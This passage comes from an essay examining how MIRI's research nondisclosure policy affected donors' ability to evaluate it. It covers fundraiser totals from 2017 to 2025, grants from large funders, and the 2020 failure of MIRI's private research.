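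No formula gives the size of that adjustment, so donors have to rely on the group's track record and on how much they trust its staff. Larks and the supporter judged these differently. Larks thought fairly well of MIRI's past work but wanted recent results. The supporter had spent years failing to follow MIRI's papers before Garrabrant and Demski explained the ideas properly, and did not mind waiting another three or four years for the next good explanation.

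### Judging MIRI by what it did publish

A researcher whose work MIRI funded took a different view in the same LessWrong discussion. They thought it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but did not see why a nondisclosure policy should disqualify it, since donors could still judge the public part. The researcher compared the private part to management overhead, which is spending that doesn't directly help anyone but is a bad measure of a charity's worth.

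This is right. In the example above, the donor's estimate would rise from 40% to 57% after a year in which the secretive group published, so public work still counts as evidence. But it probably would not have helped MIRI much with Larks, since the public work alone would have had to justify MIRI's whole budget.

The researcher also said that they published the vast majority of their work and didn't pursue research they thought would increase risk. Soares had introduced the policy partly because he thought MIRI's staff were avoiding too many ideas for the same reason. A donor could see the researcher's experience as a sign that alignment work can be done mostly in public, though Soares could reply that nobody knows what such researchers miss by avoiding ideas that seem risky.

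Someone else in the discussion mentioned that their own work at MIRI was public, so the policy had exceptions. But a donation to MIRI's general funds also paid for people whose work donors could not read.

Donors could still examine MIRI's spending. On the EA Forum, a reader of the 2019 comparison divided MIRI's spending of $6 million that year by 18 staff, got about $333,000 each, and asked where the money was going. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff and pointed to its published budgets and audited accounts. The two eventually agreed that about $142,000 per employee was a reasonable estimate of pay for 2020. The exchange explained the high figure without revealing any research, but donors could not tell from it whether the research was worth the salaries.

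MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* acknowledged that several donors had raised concerns like Larks'. Some disagreed with the policy itself, and some felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. More openness about everything except the technical work might have satisfied some of the second group.

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate who had no access to its secrets, later argued that MIRI could justify some secrecy about technical work but should be more open about management and high-level plans. She was reacting to an account of MIRI's internal rules, which said that even the existence of some projects was too dangerous to mention without going through an executive. Kosoy found this extreme and thought MIRI's supporters should have known about it. She thought it suggested overconfidence in MIRI's ability to find the right course without outside criticism.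 A donor could have formed an opinion about that rule without understanding any of the research.

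## Did the policy cost MIRI money, and what came of the research?

MIRI's winter fundraisers brought in much less after the nondisclosure policy than before it. MIRI considered the policy a possible cause, but cryptocurrency prices had also fallen since 2017, and several other things had changed. Grants more than made up for the loss, with Open Philanthropy roughly tripling its yearly support between 2018 and 2020. During the same period, the research that MIRI was keeping private went badly.

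### Three fundraisers

The 2017 fundraiser was by far MIRI's largest up to that point. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), it raised twice the amount of its third target. The next two did much less well:

| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | Average gift | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | about $7,000 | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million, all met |
| 2018 | $946,981 | 345 | about $2,700 | $500,000 met, $1.2 million missed |
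| 2019 | $601,120 | more than 259 | about $2,300 or less | $1 million missed |

The 2018 fundraiser opened four days after Soares announced the policy, so it was the first test of how donors would react. MIRI (2018) counted only 13 fewer donors than the year before, but the total raised fell by 62%. If many donors had left over secrecy, their number would probably have fallen further, although newcomers could have hidden some of the loss. MIRI reported at the time that Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in Ethereum near the end of the 2017 fundraiser, an amount equal to about half of the drop. In 2018, all cryptocurrency holders together gave about 6% of the total, or roughly $57,000, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

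The drop in 2019 is harder to interpret. The number of donors seems to have fallen by a quarter, but MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one donor and had many more of them that year. Matching funds, which a sponsor adds to other people's gifts, also distort the totals. They made up about 37% of the money in 2018, when MIRI took part in three matching campaigns. In 2019 it took part in only one, run by Facebook. The campaign's $7 million pool ran out within 14 seconds, and Facebook matched $45,915 of donations to MIRI.

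Without these matching funds, the totals are about $597,000 for 2018 and $555,000 for 2019, and the 2019 figure still includes some matching by donors' employers. Donors' own giving therefore fell by at least 7%, but probably by less than the full totals, which fell by more than a third.

### How much of the fall was due to the policy?

In MIRI's review of its 2019 fundraiser, Colm Ó Riain, who worked on MIRI's fundraising, listed eight possible reasons for the shortfall, including nondisclosure. He cited Larks' comparison as a prominent statement of donors' concerns. He did not know how much each reason mattered.

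Some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price before giving Ethereum again. Changes to US tax law in 2018 had led some supporters to adjust how much they gave and when. Others may have thought MIRI had grown so much that an extra dollar would do less good. Some donors had given up "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and now worked on the problems directly. MIRI had also encouraged people to give early, which may have moved some donations forward into 2017 and 2018. Fewer matching campaigns may have discouraged some donors. Chance could also explain part of the shortfall, because the size of a MIRI fundraiser usually depends heavily on one to four large donors, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

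Ó Riain had heard about both secrecy and Ethereum prices from donors themselves, so these explanations have better support than some of the others.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also worked on recruitment, took questions on the EA Forum before the 2019 fundraiser. He said it was unclear whether the policy had affected donations at all, which somewhat surprised him because he would have expected more people to stop giving. He had asked Bensinger, who pointed out that MIRI had announced the policy in April 2017, had suspected that it would make fundraising harder, and had then received significantly more money that year. Bensinger mentioned the cryptocurrency boom and Ó Riain's arrival in late 2016 as possible reasons for the increase, and did not claim that the policy had caused it.

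The 2017 figures are weak evidence because donors did not learn until November 2018 that secrecy had become the default. Those who gave $2.5 million in December 2017 could not yet have objected to the full policy. Shlegeris was also writing before the worst of the three results came in.

Fundraiser totals can't separate the policy's effect on donations from the effects of everything else that changed. To estimate it, one would need to know which earlier donors stopped giving and why, or compare MIRI with a charity that had similar donors, including many cryptocurrency investors, but kept publishing. Even then, the policy's effect would be hard to separate from that of MIRI's growth, as it was in Larks' case.

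Even if the policy caused the entire drop between 2018 and 2019, it cost MIRI about $346,000, or 6% of its 2019 spending. MIRI fell about $399,000 short of that year's goal, an amount that would have paid for three weeks of its 2020 budget. It had hoped to begin 2020 with enough reserves for 1.25 to 1.5 years (MIRI 2019), and it began with enough for 1.2 to 1.4.

These sums leave out donors who had already stopped giving in 2018, people who might have started giving to a more open MIRI, and gifts made outside the December campaigns. Those gifts could matter a lot, since MIRI had already raised about $4.3 million in 2018 before its fundraiser opened (MIRI 2018).

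### What the large funders relied on

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI far more after the policy than before it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy awarded most of this in February 2019, three months after Soares' announcement, and added $540,000 in November. In February 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the earlier one would provide $4.38 million a year, up from $1.4 million in 2018, and cover roughly 60% of its expected budget.

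Open Philanthropy gave few reasons for these decisions. Both times, it referred readers to its earlier write-ups and said it saw the basic pros and cons in much the same way. Its fullest recent explanation was from 2017, when a favourable expert review of logical induction had persuaded it to increase its support. The published case for more than $10 million in new grants therefore still depended largely on publicly available research.

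A committee of staff and outside advisers decided the amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read and discussed materials that the organisations had submitted. Each member then proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy had set up the committee partly because it found it hard to understand each grantee well enough to provide proper oversight. It also warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did.

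At least one other funder treated Open Philanthropy's support as evidence. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, the LessWrong moderator Oliver Habryka explained a $50,000 grant to MIRI by noting that many funders he trusted supported it, including Open Philanthropy. This is reasonable if those funders have their own information, but if they partly rely on each other, a charity can raise more and more money without anyone learning anything new about its research.

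Habryka had other reasons too. He thought logical induction showed that MIRI's methods could make progress, although he was unsure how fast. He also trusted its staff because they had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status. He took this as a strong sign of integrity, and expected them to often be right even when he couldn't see why. Larks had also asked for integrity and thought MIRI fell short, but he seems to have meant strict honesty towards donors. People who sacrifice a lot for a cause can still mislead others on its behalf, so Habryka's evidence only partly answers Larks. Habryka did not discuss the nondisclosure policy. He kept the grant small because MIRI was already well funded.

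A year later the fund gave another $100,000, and this time its reviewer addressed the policy directly. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner wrote that MIRI was challenging to evaluate, partly because it kept much of its research private. She still thought there was enough evidence of good work, citing the team's track record, some recent hires, and the acceptance of a decision theory paper by *The Journal of Philosophy*. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein had presented that paper at a workshop in 2017, so it is evidence of their ability but little evidence of what MIRI had done in private since. In the same report, another reviewer, Matt Wage, recommended a grant to the research group Rethink Priorities partly because its public output would make it "pretty clear whether they're doing good research".

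The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors choose grants, published even less about its reasons. Its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) listed only $100,000 for MIRI, all of it for AI Impacts, a separate project that MIRI hosted. The *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) listed $543,000 from Tallinn for MIRI itself, though MIRI gave the amount as $563,000. In the same round, Tallinn gave $779,000 to CHAI, Larks' preferred charity.

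The fund asks several advisers to estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and its donors decide how far to trust each adviser. The fund says this system generally favours charities that at least one adviser is excited to fund. A single adviser with private knowledge of MIRI could therefore have made a large difference, but the fund did not publish the advisers' reasons.

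None of these funders reported that anyone had read MIRI's unpublished research, though Larks had suggested that major donors might read it and vouch for it. Open Philanthropy's committee may have received confidential material, since it read whatever MIRI submitted, but this would have helped small donors only if they had been told about it. Small donors could see that the large funders trusted MIRI, but not whether that trust came from better information.

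### What happened to the research

In December 2019 Soares was still hopeful despite the slow progress. He told donors he felt a little less confused each week. He gave the example that the team might realise that order theory, the mathematics of ordering things, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some "reasonably soon".

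A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The slow pace had also discouraged him. If AGI might arrive fairly soon, he thought, it was better to drop a slow project for one with a real chance of succeeding in time.

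Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. MIRI had no new plan yet, but it considered gathering researchers with a wider range of approaches, committing to an entirely new approach, or reusing parts of the old one. It did not hold a fundraiser that winter, saying that it had received strong support during the year and would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

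MIRI spent about $17 million between 2018 and 2020. The abandoned directions were its largest focus in those years, although it did not say what share of the money went to them. It continued its work on agent foundations, and chose two public results as the most interesting of 2020: Garrabrant's new model of agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Much of its other work was also private, and MIRI warned that the public part was not representative.

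The research's failure shows how little donors could learn from MIRI's progress reports. The December 2019 report was too optimistic even though it came from the person best placed to judge, so Larks was right to give such reports little weight. The failure alone doesn't prove that the research was a poor bet, since anyone who funds attempts at a very hard problem should expect most of them to fail.

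The supporter who had argued with him on LessWrong had feared that he would learn of such a failure only years later, but MIRI announced it less than four years after starting the work. Soares had still sounded hopeful a year before the announcement. This is fairly good evidence of candour, although outsiders have only MIRI's account of when its leaders lost hope.

But MIRI did not explain what it had tried in enough technical detail for others to learn from it. If MIRI had published the project, outside researchers could have helped work out which of Soares' three explanations was correct, and avoided repeating the mistake.

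A forum reader later suggested that MIRI publish basic facts even about its dangerous projects, such as how many hours had gone into them and whether they were still active. Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI at the time, replied that MIRI had made its research closed by default because it feared speeding up AI. He said this fear was not why MIRI declined to publish complete lists of its outputs and spending, though it did publish some of this information in some years. By his account, MIRI could have told donors more about how it used their money without revealing dangerous information.

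### Funding after 2020

MIRI received the largest donation in its history five months after it announced the failure. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported a gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The anonymous donor, a cryptocurrency investor, had also given $1.01 million in Ethereum in 2017. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the new gift in each of the next four years, and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin also gave MIRI $4,378,159 that week.

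These gifts support Ó Riain's explanation about cryptocurrency. Two of MIRI's biggest donors from 2017 gave again, undeterred by the policy or the failed research. Together they gave about 33 times what the whole 2019 fundraiser raised. The gifts are much weaker evidence about donors of ordinary means, who had less money to risk and had to choose between charities more carefully.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would shift its focus from technical research to policy and public outreach (MIRI, 2024). By the end of that year it had $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund the new work (MIRI, 2024).

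In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the total raised at about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This was a record for a MIRI fundraiser despite another fall in cryptocurrency prices. About 350 people gave, nearly as many as in 2017, and 195 of them were new donors. MIRI was now raising money for public campaigning and policy work, so the result is weak evidence of whether these donors would have funded secret research.

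Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The fundraiser and these two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, had already paid for most of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, contributing $6,243,750 according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020).
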